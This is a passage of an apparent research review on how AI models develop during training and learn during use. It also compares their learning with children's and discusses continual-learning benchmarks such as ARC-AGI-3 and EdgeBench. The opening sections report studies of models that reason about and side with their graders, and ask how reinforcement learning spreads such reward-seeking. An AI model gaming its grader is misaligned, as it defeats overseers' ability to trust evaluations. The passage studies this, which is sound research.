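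It is less clear that reinforcement learning usually has this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on OLMo 3, using public checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result. But it is a reason not to assume that every model trained with an automatic grader will become a reward-seeker.

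A better test of the final model would have found most of what matters for safety. Researchers could get the late checkpoint's 87% and 9% from that checkpoint alone, and those figures are alarming even without the earlier ones. The ordinary score failed because it couldn't distinguish two motives, and Højmark and colleagues solved that problem by inventing a new test.

The earlier checkpoint was needed to find out where the behaviour came from, because any model might side with the grader after reading millions of words about it. That checkpoint serves as a control because it had the same extra training, and it responded much less. This suggests that something in the later part of the run increased the tendency, although it doesn't identify what. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints during training, when developers can still change the grader or the tasks.

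### Why a trait spreads during training

Apollo Research, the safety organisation that carried out the o3 study with OpenAI, has shifted its focus to how training produces a model's behaviour, for similar reasons. *Apollo Update May 2026* ranks tests of today's models second, because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait can be any recognisable feature of a model's outputs, such as reasoning about the grader. The framework quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so researchers can compare and test explanations they previously argued about in words.

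A simplified example, which leaves out most of what the framework covers, shows how such a pressure works. Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve thinking about the grader. These answers earn an average reward of 0.7, and the others earn 0.5. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward, the new share is

(0.10 × 0.7) / (0.10 × 0.7 + 0.90 × 0.5) ≈ 13.5%.

After ten such rounds the share would be about 76%, even though nobody meant to reward thinking about the grader. A final test would show the 76% but not whether the trait spread because it earned more reward or was common from the start.

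More varied training may also make reward-seeking more likely, a hypothesis that *Physics of RL* draws from a simple mathematical model of training. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there gets as much practice as a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the developer splits them evenly among 100 environments, each local trick gets only 100 attempts, while the general habit can still benefit from all 10,000.

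In the mathematical model, reward-seeking could win even when it was very rare at the start, if training was varied enough. Each tenfold reduction in its starting probability required increasing the variety of training by a roughly constant factor.

Developers often add variety to training to stop models from learning narrow tricks. If the hypothesis is right, this variety also favours reward-seeking. But careful reading and arithmetic work across many environments too, so varied training should also favour them. Whether reward-seeking spreads faster than these skills depends on how common it is at the start and how much extra reward it earns, which a developer would have to measure.

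Researchers could test the hypothesis by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one on a few environments and the other on many, and then measuring each copy's grader gap. The two finished models would be enough to show whether variety made a difference. Checkpoints could also show whether reward-seeking grew steadily in the varied run or appeared only after the model had exhausted the easier ways of earning reward.

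## Do models develop as children do?

Chang and Bergen found that language models and children acquire words in quite different orders. Researchers have since compared the two on grammar, physics, vocabulary and reasoning, and have found some resemblances. But the most striking ones rest on very few test items, and several of the studies don't follow a single model through its training.

### Three grammatical structures

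Children usually produce simple sentences such as "The boy sang" before questions such as "What sound does a cow make?" Sentences with a relative clause, such as "The boy that I saw sang", come later still. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) tested whether language models learn these structures in the same order. They trained 48 copies of GPT-2 on the same Wikipedia articles, each from a different random starting point, and tested each copy every 100 training steps.

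The tests consisted of 96 sets of minimal pairs. By the end of training, every copy scored above chance on 64 of them. The copies learned these 64 in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.74 between any two copies. Nearly all the skills began to improve within the first 300 steps, including those that took longest to learn. This looks more like Siegler's overlapping waves than a staircase, but nobody tests children often enough to know whether their grammar develops the same way.

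The children's data came from recordings of 54 Hebrew speakers aged between 18 months and almost six years. A child counted as having learned a structure if it appeared in a sample of about 150 utterances. Only three of the structures matched tests used on the models. A model counted as having learned a structure once its accuracy passed 55%. Of the 48 copies, 46 learned the three structures in the same order as the children.

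Three structures can be learned in six orders, so Evanson and colleagues put the probability of this result by chance at one in 6⁴⁶. That calculation treats the copies as independent, but they had the same design and read the same text, which would make them learn in similar orders. Even if the order they shared were unrelated to the order in which children learn, the two would match one time in six. Testing more structures, or models trained on different texts, would be more convincing than training more copies.

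The order also depends on what counts as learning. To rank all the tests, the researchers used a different criterion, the point at which a model reached 90% of its own final accuracy. By that criterion, matching subject and verb in a simple sentence was among the last skills to appear. This is probably because the criterion sets a lower threshold for skills on which the model's final accuracy is lower. A model that finishes at 55% on a hard structure needs only 49.5% to count as having learned it, which an untrained model can get by guessing, while a model that finishes at 95% on an easy structure needs 85.5%.

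A model that passed the tests may not have learned the grammar. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" by looking at the nearest noun, "lady". This shortcut fails in "The cats of the lady are hungry". On relative clauses, the 48 models did no better than chance when the shortcut failed, so they had not really reached the children's third stage. A larger GPT-2 that had read far more text scored above 75% on such sentences.

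### When should a block fall?

Infants can't answer questions about physics, so psychologists often use a method called violation of expectation. They show an infant a possible event and an impossible one, such as a block that stays up with too little support. If the infant looks longer at the impossible event, she probably expected something else to happen. Using this method, the psychologist Renée Baillargeon found that the rules infants use to judge whether a block will stay up become more complex with age.

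Researchers can give a similar test to a neural network that predicts videos, by measuring surprise instead of looking time. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics*, Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2022) trained such a network on 100,000 short computer-generated videos of two blocks. They made one possible and one impossible test video for each of Baillargeon's rules. Throughout training, they measured how much more surprise each impossible video produced than its possible counterpart, then fitted a straight line to the results.

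| What the infant considers | Age of infants | Slope of the network's line |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the blocks touch | 3 months | 0.390 |
| Whether one block is on top of the other | 5 months | 0.261 |
| How much the blocks overlap | 6.5 months | 0.170 |
| How the blocks' shapes distribute their weight | 12.5 months | 0.059 |

The slopes fell in the order in which infants learn the rules. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues took this as support for the idea that children's minds develop through something like the gradual reduction of error in training. Four rules can come in 24 orders, so a match by chance was fairly unlikely. But a slope shows how quickly the extra surprise grew, not when the network learned the rule. The slope might be steeper for touching blocks just because a floating block looks very different from a falling one. With one pair of videos per rule, nobody could tell whether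 the network had learned the rule or was reacting to something peculiar to those videos.

The same researchers ran a larger test a year later, and the resemblance disappeared. *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz, 2023) used 80 pairs of videos for each rule and counted how often the impossible video was harder for the network to predict. The network learned three of the four block rules, but at about the same rate, and it did second best on shape, which infants learn last. Going back to the 2022 measure of surprise made little difference, so the change more likely came from the larger set of test videos or from counting pairs instead of measuring the size of the surprise.

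They also tested a rival theory, that children develop because their minds become able to hold more complex ideas. The training of these networks minimises, roughly,

prediction error + β × new information stored from each frame.

A high β penalizes the network for storing details, so it has to work with a simpler description of the scene. Fully trained networks with lower and lower values of β did not master the rules in the infants' order, although the theory predicted that they would.

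The network differed most clearly from infants on collisions. Infants at first expect a struck object to move equally far whatever the size of the object that hits it. At about eight months, they also start to think that tall objects won't move when hit. The network never made either mistake. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest that infants form the second belief because they begin to move around and find that most tall things, such as walls and furniture, stay put. The network had only watched simple videos in which tall objects did move. If this explanation is right, a network trained on video from infants' head cameras might learn the same false belief about tall objects.

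A simpler experiment in 2019 found the same order as in children, both for blocks and for hidden objects. It used flat images and a different kind of network, and gave the network the right answers during training. Nobody has worked out which of these differences matters.

### Comparing mistakes

The collision experiment shows why it helps to compare mistakes as well as scores. Suppose that children and two models hear the word "swordfish" and choose among four pictures. These figures are invented:

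| | Swordfish | Shark | Parrot | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 60% | 30% | 7% | 3% |
| Model A | 60% | 28% | 8% | 4% |
| Model B | 60% | 5% | 15% | 20% |

All three are right 60% of the time. The children and model A mostly confuse the swordfish with another sea creature, so they probably know roughly what the word means. Model B seems to guess when it doesn't know. A standard measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

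D = Σ h × ln(h / m),

where h is the share of children who chose a picture, m is the model's share, and the sum covers all four pictures. D is about 0.003 for model A and 0.43 for model B.

*DevBench* uses a version of this measure for most of its seven language tasks. In its vocabulary task, 1,780 people, from three-year-olds to adults, chose among four pictures. Other tasks use toddlers' looking times, a grammar test for 11- and 12-year-olds, and the first word people think of when they hear another.

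The researchers tested OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, at 32 checkpoints during its training. On the vocabulary task, the early checkpoints answered most like younger children and the later ones most like older children and adults. This is some of the best evidence that model development resembles child development, because it follows a single model through training and compares wrong answers as well as right ones. OpenCLIP's answers also became more like people's on the toddlers' task and two grammar tasks.

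On the three tasks about meaning, the model's similarity to people during training stayed flat for word association, rose and then fell for infants' object categories, and declined for adults' judgements of which objects are alike. But two of these tasks may be poor measures. On word association, an untrained network and all nine trained models scored 0.495, so the task could not detect any effect of training.

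The object task used the looking times of 73 infants. An untrained network's similarity to the infants was 0.246, compared with 0.031 for the trained OpenCLIP. The similarity between one half of the infants and the other was only 0.251. An untrained network has not learned any categories, so the infants may have been responding to simple features such as colour, or the match may be due to chance.

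Larger samples of children would help. *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input* (2026) describes a way to get them for infants by combining many studies of the same ability and using the infants' ages to explain why the results differ. The resulting curve depends less on any one small experiment.

The LEVANTE project has begun to collect data from older children on a larger scale. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 with 22 models that can process both images and text. The children lived in Colombia (1,020), Germany (339) and Canada (188). The six tasks covered mathematics, vocabulary, understanding sentences, reasoning about other people's beliefs, completing visual patterns and mentally rotating shapes.

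The researchers compared models and children on which tasks were hard, which questions within a task were hard, and which wrong answers they chose. Larger and more accurate models matched children more closely on which tasks were hard, though even the best matched them less closely than two groups of children matched each other. Within tasks, the agreement was mostly positive but small. For example, fractions were relatively hard for children, while addition was relatively hard for models. All the models scored close to chance on mental rotation.

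Wrong answers showed a different pattern. In mathematics, sentence understanding and reasoning about beliefs, the largest models made errors most like those of high-ability children, while the smallest made errors most like those of low-ability children, who were often younger. In vocabulary and visual patterns, how closely a model's errors matched children's depended more on the particular model than on its size.

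Some of the match between small models and low-ability children may come from guessing. A model that often guesses will spread its answers over all the options, and so will a group of children who don't know the answer. The divergence measure also heavily penalises a model that never gives an answer some children give. Tan and colleagues ran most models ten times per question and replaced a share of zero with 10⁻¹². If 10% of children choose an option that a model never chose, this alone adds about 2.5 to D. But a model with a 10% chance of choosing that option on each attempt has a 35% chance of never choosing it in ten attempts. Models with more varied answers are less likely to incur the penalty. More attempts per question or a less extreme substitute for zero would reduce this problem.

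### Size, words and days

The result for small models is not a finding about development, because a small model that has finished training is not an early version of a large one. It may have trained on as much data as the large one, but it has fewer weights to store what it learned. If a small model confuses sharks with swordfish and a large one doesn't, we can't conclude that the large one went through a stage of confusing them.

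This problem is worse than in cross-sectional studies of children, since a typical six-year-old will become a ten-year-old. Tan and colleagues would have preferred to follow individual models, but knew of no prominent family of image-and-text models with published checkpoints. They also found that small models' scores could depend heavily on the prompt. One with 0.8 billion weights scored from 48% to 84% on vocabulary. The main experiment used one simple prompt for nearly all the models, which makes the comparison fairer but may understate what some of them know.

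The amount of training text is a more natural substitute for age, but it doesn't behave much like age either. In *BABYREASONINGBENCH*, Dhole (2026) gave 19 reasoning tasks from child psychology to two BabyLM models, one trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million. The model trained on more text did better on ten tasks and worse on seven, and the averages were almost the same, at 52% and 54%. On one task about working out causes, the score fell from 82% to 18%. Each task had only 11 questions, ten of them variants of the first, so a quirk in the original wording could easily have caused this drop. The similar averages are better evidence that ten times as much text did not make the model generally more mature.

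When a model learns from the kind of experience a child has, researchers can measure its progress over time in the child's terms. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) plots one model's training in equivalent days of a child's waking experience. Models trained on other data can't be placed on that axis, so the graph shows only their final results.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BabyVLM-V2*, also trained a model on a child's-eye view of the world. They used recordings from head cameras worn by three infants between the ages of 6 and 32 months. For the test, they adapted the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of standard assessments for young children released in 2025. They replaced its cartoons with images from the recordings and turned its visual tests into ten tasks. These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

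| | All tasks | Picture vocabulary | Memory | Which has more? (made-up images) | Which has more? (video frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 31.8 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Infant-trained model | 55.2 | 27.4 | 75.3 | 98.4 | 52.8 |
| GPT-4o | 74.6 | 93.7 | 99.7 | 87.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.6 | 95.0 | 99.9 | 88.9 | 86.6 |
| Adults | 93.0 | 91.8 | 97.9 | 98.2 | 96.4 |

The infant-trained model beat GPT-5 at saying which made-up image contained more objects, but it scored close to chance on ordinary video frames. It had practised on about 11,000 such questions with made-up images, so its advantage looks like the result of training on the test task. Practice didn't always help, since the model barely beat chance on picture vocabulary after almost 64,000 examples. It also scored close to chance on two tasks it had not practised. Children take the original tests without anything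 like this preparation.

Wang and colleagues have no results from children on their version of the tasks, but they have begun a survey that they expect to take a couple of years. Until it is finished, the benchmark can show how well a model does after infant-like experience and a lot of practice, but not whether the model makes the same mistakes as an infant.

### The same curve from different mechanisms

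A model and a group of children could learn many structures in the same order, and make the same mistakes on the way, but still learn them differently. For example, children might learn relative clauses after simple sentences because a relative clause is built from the same parts, whereas a model might learn them in the same order because relative clauses are rarer in its training text.

In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) argue that in studies of model development generally, similar curves are only a correlation and don't establish a shared mechanism. A match in a single model shows at most that a system of that kind can produce the pattern. The match also depends on how researchers translate a model's output into something comparable with human behaviour. For example, Evanson and colleagues' two criteria for learning a structure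 put simple sentences at opposite ends of the learning order.

Shah and colleagues recommend changing something about the learner and checking whether its curve moves as the theory predicts. Researchers could change the training data, its order or the model's design. To test the three grammatical structures, they could train GPT-2 on text in which relative clauses are as common as simple sentences. If frequency determines the order of learning, the model should now learn relative clauses earlier, but if complexity determines it, the model should still learn simple sentences first. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate these explanations.

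This would show why the model learns in that order, but we would still need evidence about children. Researchers can't control everything a child hears, but they could compare languages or families in which relative clauses are more or less common. If the model's order changed with frequency and children's did not, the model and children would probably be learning simple sentences first for different reasons.

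*Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) reports an experiment on how models learn the meanings of verbs. The researchers trained models on different sorts of text and disrupted the word order to see how much the models relied on it. Models trained on speech to children coped better with the disruption than models trained on written text, but models trained on conversations between adults also coped well. The advantage therefore seems to come from spoken language in general. Without the adult conversations, the researchers could easily have concluded, wrongly, that parents' speech is specially suited to teaching words.

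*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared BabyLM entries and similar models, and found that training on more child-directed speech, or more transcribed speech of any kind, did not consistently improve their grammar. GPT-2 got the same score on the BLiMP grammar benchmark whether it was trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues argue that realistic input should make a difference to a realistic model of a child, so the models and children are probably doing different computations.

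They may be right, but this evidence is indirect. Among the Tsimane, an Indigenous people in Bolivia, adults rarely speak directly to young children, and the children still learn to talk. Bazin and colleagues reply that children's input is still all speech, so the share of speech should matter. But a transcript leaves out the speaker's tone and gestures and the objects in view, and any of these might be what helps a child. The comparison also relies on final scores, but childlike input might change the order in which a model learns structures without changing how well it knows them at the end.

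### When does the resemblance matter?

A model doesn't have to develop like a child to be useful. GPT-5 came close to adult performance on Wang and colleagues' tasks without an infant's experience. The physics network never went through the stage in which infants expect tall objects to be unable to move, which made it a worse model of an infant but meant it avoided that mistake. People choosing a model to help with their work have little reason to care whether it made children's mistakes while learning.

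The resemblance matters much more to someone who wants to use models to study children. Linguists have long disagreed about whether children need innate knowledge of grammar to learn a language from the little they hear. If a model without such knowledge mastered grammar from a childlike amount of text, it would show that grammar can be learned without it. Current models haven't done this. The best BabyLM model in Bazin and colleagues' review scored 86% on the BLiMP grammar test after training on 100 million words, not far below the roughly 90% typical of individual adults. But models trained on up to 50 million words were barely above chance at recognising correctly formed questions of the kind linguists argue about. As Bazin and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that innate knowledge is necessary, since a better model might succeed.

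Researchers can also run experiments on models that they could never run on children, such as removing every relative clause from a model's input to see what else it fails to learn. The results are more likely to apply to children if the model already resembles them in relevant ways, including the mistakes it makes.

Comparisons with children can also be useful to people who care only about AI, because a model that can do something hard may still fail at easier things that children learn first. We tend to assume that anyone who can do the hard thing can do the easier ones, so a teacher who sees a pupil add fractions doesn't check whether she can count. In Tan and colleagues' mathematics task, models did worst on questions that asked them to count objects in a picture. Someone who plans to use a model to check stock from photographs should therefore test its counting, even if it is good at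 fractions.

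## How is learning measured after training, during interaction?

Developers usually freeze an AI model's weights before they release it. Tests of its checkpoints show how it changed during training, but not whether it will get better at a job after doing it for a week.

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish three ways a system can change after release. It can learn within a session, as a coding agent does when it reads an error message and tries a better fix, but it loses the lesson when the session ends. It can also keep notes or files outside the model, so what a user says today can affect its answers next month. Both kinds are already common. Researchers are also working on a third kind, in which systems keep adjusting their weights as people use them.

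Some of these changes are much easier to undo than others. Anyone can start a new session or delete a note, but removing one lesson from a model's weights is hard because each weight affects many abilities. This matters for measurement because the best way to find out what a system has learned from an experience is to compare it with a copy that lacks that experience.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

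In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence based on learning, in a paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet thought that skill at a task was poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. He defined intelligence instead as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns what it knows and experiences into skill at new tasks. In simplified form,

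intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is the share of a solution that the system had when it started. Experience is the share it gained from relevant new information while learning. Difficulty is the share that practice could not supply and that the system had to reach by generalising. If the best solution to the practice problems also solves the test, the difficulty is zero and the system gets no credit, however high its score.

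Two hypothetical systems learn a game equally well, with a skill of 1 and a difficulty of 0.5. The first started with 0.1 of what it needed and got 0.3 from playing, so its efficiency is (1 × 0.5) / (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.25. The second started with 0.6 and got 0.2 from playing, so its efficiency is (1 × 0.5) / (0.6 + 0.2) ≈ 0.63. The second system needed less practice, but by Chollet's definition it is half as intelligent because it knew much more at the start.

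Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system. Chollet defines them using the length of the shortest computer program that solves a task, which no general method can find. It is also very hard to estimate how much training on trillions of words has already prepared a model for a supposedly new game. Practical tests therefore use unfamiliar tasks to limit the value of prior knowledge, and measure experience with a simple count, such as moves or hours.

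### Four ways to score the same learning

Three hypothetical systems work through five sessions of similar tasks. One improves from 60% to 65%, another from 30% to 65%, and the third stays at 90%.

| System | Score in each session (%) | Final score | Gain | Average score | Sessions to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60, 62, 63, 64, 65 | 65 | 5 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Q | 30, 45, 55, 62, 65 | 65 | 35 | 51.4 | 4 |
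| R | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 0 | 90.0 | 1 |

The final score ranks R first, with P and Q tied. Gain ranks Q first and R last. The average score (the area under the learning curve divided by the number of sessions) ranks R first and Q last, because Q's low early scores reduce its average. Trials to criterion, counted here in sessions, also ranks Q last, while P and R tie because both met the criterion immediately. With a criterion of 80%, P and Q would tie instead, because neither reaches it.

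R is the better choice for a week's work. Someone who expects to give a system many unfamiliar jobs might prefer Q, although the table doesn't show that Q would improve as much on a different kind of task. R had only ten points left to gain, so its lack of gain doesn't mean it can't learn.

Researchers can partly allow for this by dividing the gain by the room for improvement. P gained 5 of a possible 40 points (12.5%), Q gained 35 of 70 (50%), and R gained 0 of 10 (0%). Physics teachers have long used this ratio to compare classes that start a course with different amounts of knowledge.

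None of these numbers shows that experience caused the change. If the tasks became easier, a copy of Q that forgot everything after each session might also have risen from 30% to 60%, so only five of Q's 35 points would be due to learning. If the tasks became harder, a copy of R without memory of earlier sessions might have fallen from 90% to 75%, so learning would have added 15 points to R's final score even though its curve is flat.

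Testers can measure what a system learns during interaction by giving the system and a copy of it the same tasks, and wiping the copy's memory before each one. Both use the same model and face the same difficulty, so any reliable difference between them comes from experience. Psychologists studying children, by contrast, have to use a control group of other children, who may differ from the first group in many ways.

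### Learning an unfamiliar database

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley, and other institutions, includes this control. AI agents work through sequences of related problems in six areas, including software, sales forecasting and poker. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon product reviews. The tables and columns have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products.

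The agent can query the database 15 times per question, and its reward is the share of these queries it doesn't use. If it answers the first question with 12 queries and the tenth with 3, its reward rises from 20% to 80%. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so the agent has to work out which parts of what it learned earlier are now wrong.

Asawa and colleagues needed problems that shared a hidden structure no model could already know from training. They couldn't use a series of questions from an existing benchmark, because answering one rarely helps with the next. Two or three experts in each area checked that the problems were realistic and that experience should help.

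Each agent does every sequence with its experience and again without it. The main measure of learning is

normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without),

using average rewards. If an agent averages 0.40 out of 1 without experience, a normalised gain of 25% means that it averages 0.55 with experience. These are some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals:

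| How the agent keeps its experience | Model | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 |
| Mem0, which stores and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 |
| Full history in the prompt | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 |
| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 |

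Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than special memory systems. With Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the notepads did worse than the full history. ACE, the most expensive system they tested, also did worse. But Mem0 did as well as the full history with the same model, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro a notepad did slightly better. Each sequence has only tens of problems, and a full history might work less well after hundreds. In the conference talk *Beyond Static Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) accepts that longer sequences would be a harder test.

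Gain can also make a weak system look good. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad gained 18.2%, but it ended up only slightly better than GPT-5.4 with no memory. A low starting score leaves more room for improvement, which a developer could exploit. Asawa therefore wants testers to report reward, gain and cost together.

Some of the gain comes from remembering facts, without discovering a rule. In one sequence, the agent gets 90 radio scans and has to report which frequencies are in use, including those of transmitters that have gone quiet. Suppose the transmitters occupy 100 MHz in total, but those active during a scan occupy only 60 MHz. A copy of the agent with no memory can report only those 60 MHz and score 0.6, while an agent that keeps a list of every frequency it has seen in use can score 1. Keeping this list is useful learning, but a simple program could do it.

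Agents had more trouble combining old and new information. One model lowered a sales forecast that was too high. When the new forecast turned out to be too low, the model went back to the original number instead of trying something in between, apparently because it had not retained the reason for lowering the forecast. Another agent dismissed useful notes as belonging to a different study.

These results date from June 2026, and the models tested are now well behind the best ones. The results are better evidence about how to measure learning than about how well current agents learn.

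### New games without instructions

Asawa and colleagues compare an agent with itself, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark compares agents with people learning the same games. Comparing agents with people in this way is close to the integration tests that Dupoux and colleagues proposed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 with 135 games, 110 of them private.

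*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical paper, describes how the games work. A player sees a grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square, but gets no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to work out the rules by trying things, and guess what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. In Chollet's terms, they tried to equalise prior knowledge, and they use the number of actions as a measure of experience.

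Ten members of the public tried each game. For every level, the foundation ranked the people who finished it by how few actions they used, and took the middle person as the human baseline (or, if there were two in the middle, the one who used more actions). An agent's score for a level is

(human actions / agent's actions)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. If the person needed 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 would score 1%. Later levels count for more. To save money, the foundation usually stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions, when it could score at most 4% anyway.

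The foundation's claim that people can solve every game means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one, not that a typical person could finish all 135. The score also ignores how long an agent thinks between actions. GPT-6 Astra's best run used moves efficiently but cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game.

When the benchmark came out, the best model scored 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra had needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels.

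Much of this improvement depends on what the model can remember between moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. Its "provider adapter" also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives standard scores for newer models, which makes it possible to compare the two set-ups:

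| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The comparison is like a weaker version of the memory wipe, because the same model plays the same games with less access to its past. GPT-6 Astra scores about 37 points lower without that access. Extensive reasoning before each move matters much less if the model can remember. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

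OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the software around a model as well as the model. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded that its standard set-up makes comparisons fair because it leaves out each company's special settings. The adapter scores are more useful to customers who will use the adapter's features. Researchers who want to compare models have a harder choice, because the standard set-up lowers some models' scores more than others. It lowers Gemini 4 Argon's score by about 48 points and Fable 5.2's by about 17, and it moves Fable ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. But the adapter scores are now so close to 100% that they barely separate the models.

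Preparation is also difficult to rule out. The foundation tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official leaderboard, but outsiders can't check everything a company trained on. Google's Gemini 3 once used the correct colour code for an earlier ARC benchmark without being given it, so ARC material had probably been in its training data. If a developer trains a model on thousands of similar games, the model brings more prior knowledge to a new one, so finishing it in few moves is less impressive by Chollet's definition.

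The competition version of ARC-AGI-3 allows such preparation but limits computing power and cuts off the internet. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that reached 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games. It tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules, then records in files which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. The files remain available when the history becomes too long for the model to read. They also make the agent's learning unusually easy to study, because anyone can open them after each level and see which rules it had recorded.

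### Twelve hours on one problem

Most ARC-AGI-3 games take people a few minutes. *EdgeBench*, which ByteDance published in July 2026, measures agents over at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. These include scientific data analysis, large software projects, mathematical proofs and legal work. Human experts needed about 57 hours per task on average.

An agent can run its own tests any number of times. It can also submit work to a separate judge, which checks the work against hidden cases and returns feedback. The testing software also scores the agent's work at fixed intervals, but doesn't show the agent these scores, so the agent can't learn from them.

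| Model | Score after 2 hours | Score after 12 hours | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

GLM-5.1 finished behind GPT-5.4 but improved more after the second hour.

Each score is the agent's best result so far, so it can't fall, but it can rise by luck. An agent with a 20% chance of solving a problem on any attempt has a 74% chance of solving it at least once in six attempts, even if it learns nothing. ByteDance's researchers therefore compared two 12-hour setups for Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. In one, it worked continuously. In the other, it started from scratch every two hours, and the researchers kept the best of the six results. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

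Luck and extra attempts can't explain that difference of 6.9 points. But learning may not explain all of it, because the continuous agent also kept its unfinished work. A half-built program takes less time to finish than a new one, even if the agent has learned nothing. To separate the two effects, researchers could give a fresh copy of the agent the half-built program without the record of how the original wrote it. If the copy did as well as the original from then on, the unfinished program would matter more than the experience of writing it.

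ByteDance's researchers also compared how fast successive generations of models learn. They chose 18 tasks on which the models scored similarly low on their first attempts, then measured how much each model improved in two hours. The improvement was roughly eight times as large for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) as for GPT-5-Codex (September 2025), and the researchers estimate that it doubles about every three months.

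Choosing tasks with similar starting scores helps stop stronger models from looking like better learners just because they start higher. However, models with equal first scores may still differ in prior knowledge. A newer model might have learned a good method in training but need one error message before it can apply it. It would then improve faster partly because of what it had already learned. The newer models did turn a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so submitting more often doesn't fully explain their gains.

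Averaged over all 134 tasks, each model's scores closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β determines how steep the curve is. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of one hour and β = 1, the score would be 30 after one hour, 40 after two and about 55 after 12. The researchers explain the shape by supposing that a task has many small parts, and that solving one makes related parts easier. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow again at the end because little is left to solve.

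That explanation is plausible, but the fit is weak evidence for it because several other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. Progress on single tasks also looks nothing like the average curve. In one task, an agent reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal made 224 submissions, but only 27 noticeably improved its best score. Its progress came in a few jumps separated by long flat stretches. Averaging across tasks smooths out such jumps, just as averaging across children smoothed out their sudden discoveries of how to sort picture cards.

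The curve is still useful for prediction. The researchers fitted it to the first six and a half hours and predicted the average score for the remaining time to within about one point. Predictions for a single agent on a single task would probably be less accurate.

### Predicting how a system will change

Pacchiardi and colleagues address the harder problem of how a particular assistant will change as a particular customer uses it, which a company needs to know. They describe a system at any moment by its behavioural profile, a list of its capabilities (what it can do) and propensities (what it tends to do). Tests at release measure only the starting profile. The profile changes as the system learns, and they call the course of these changes its behavioural trajectory.

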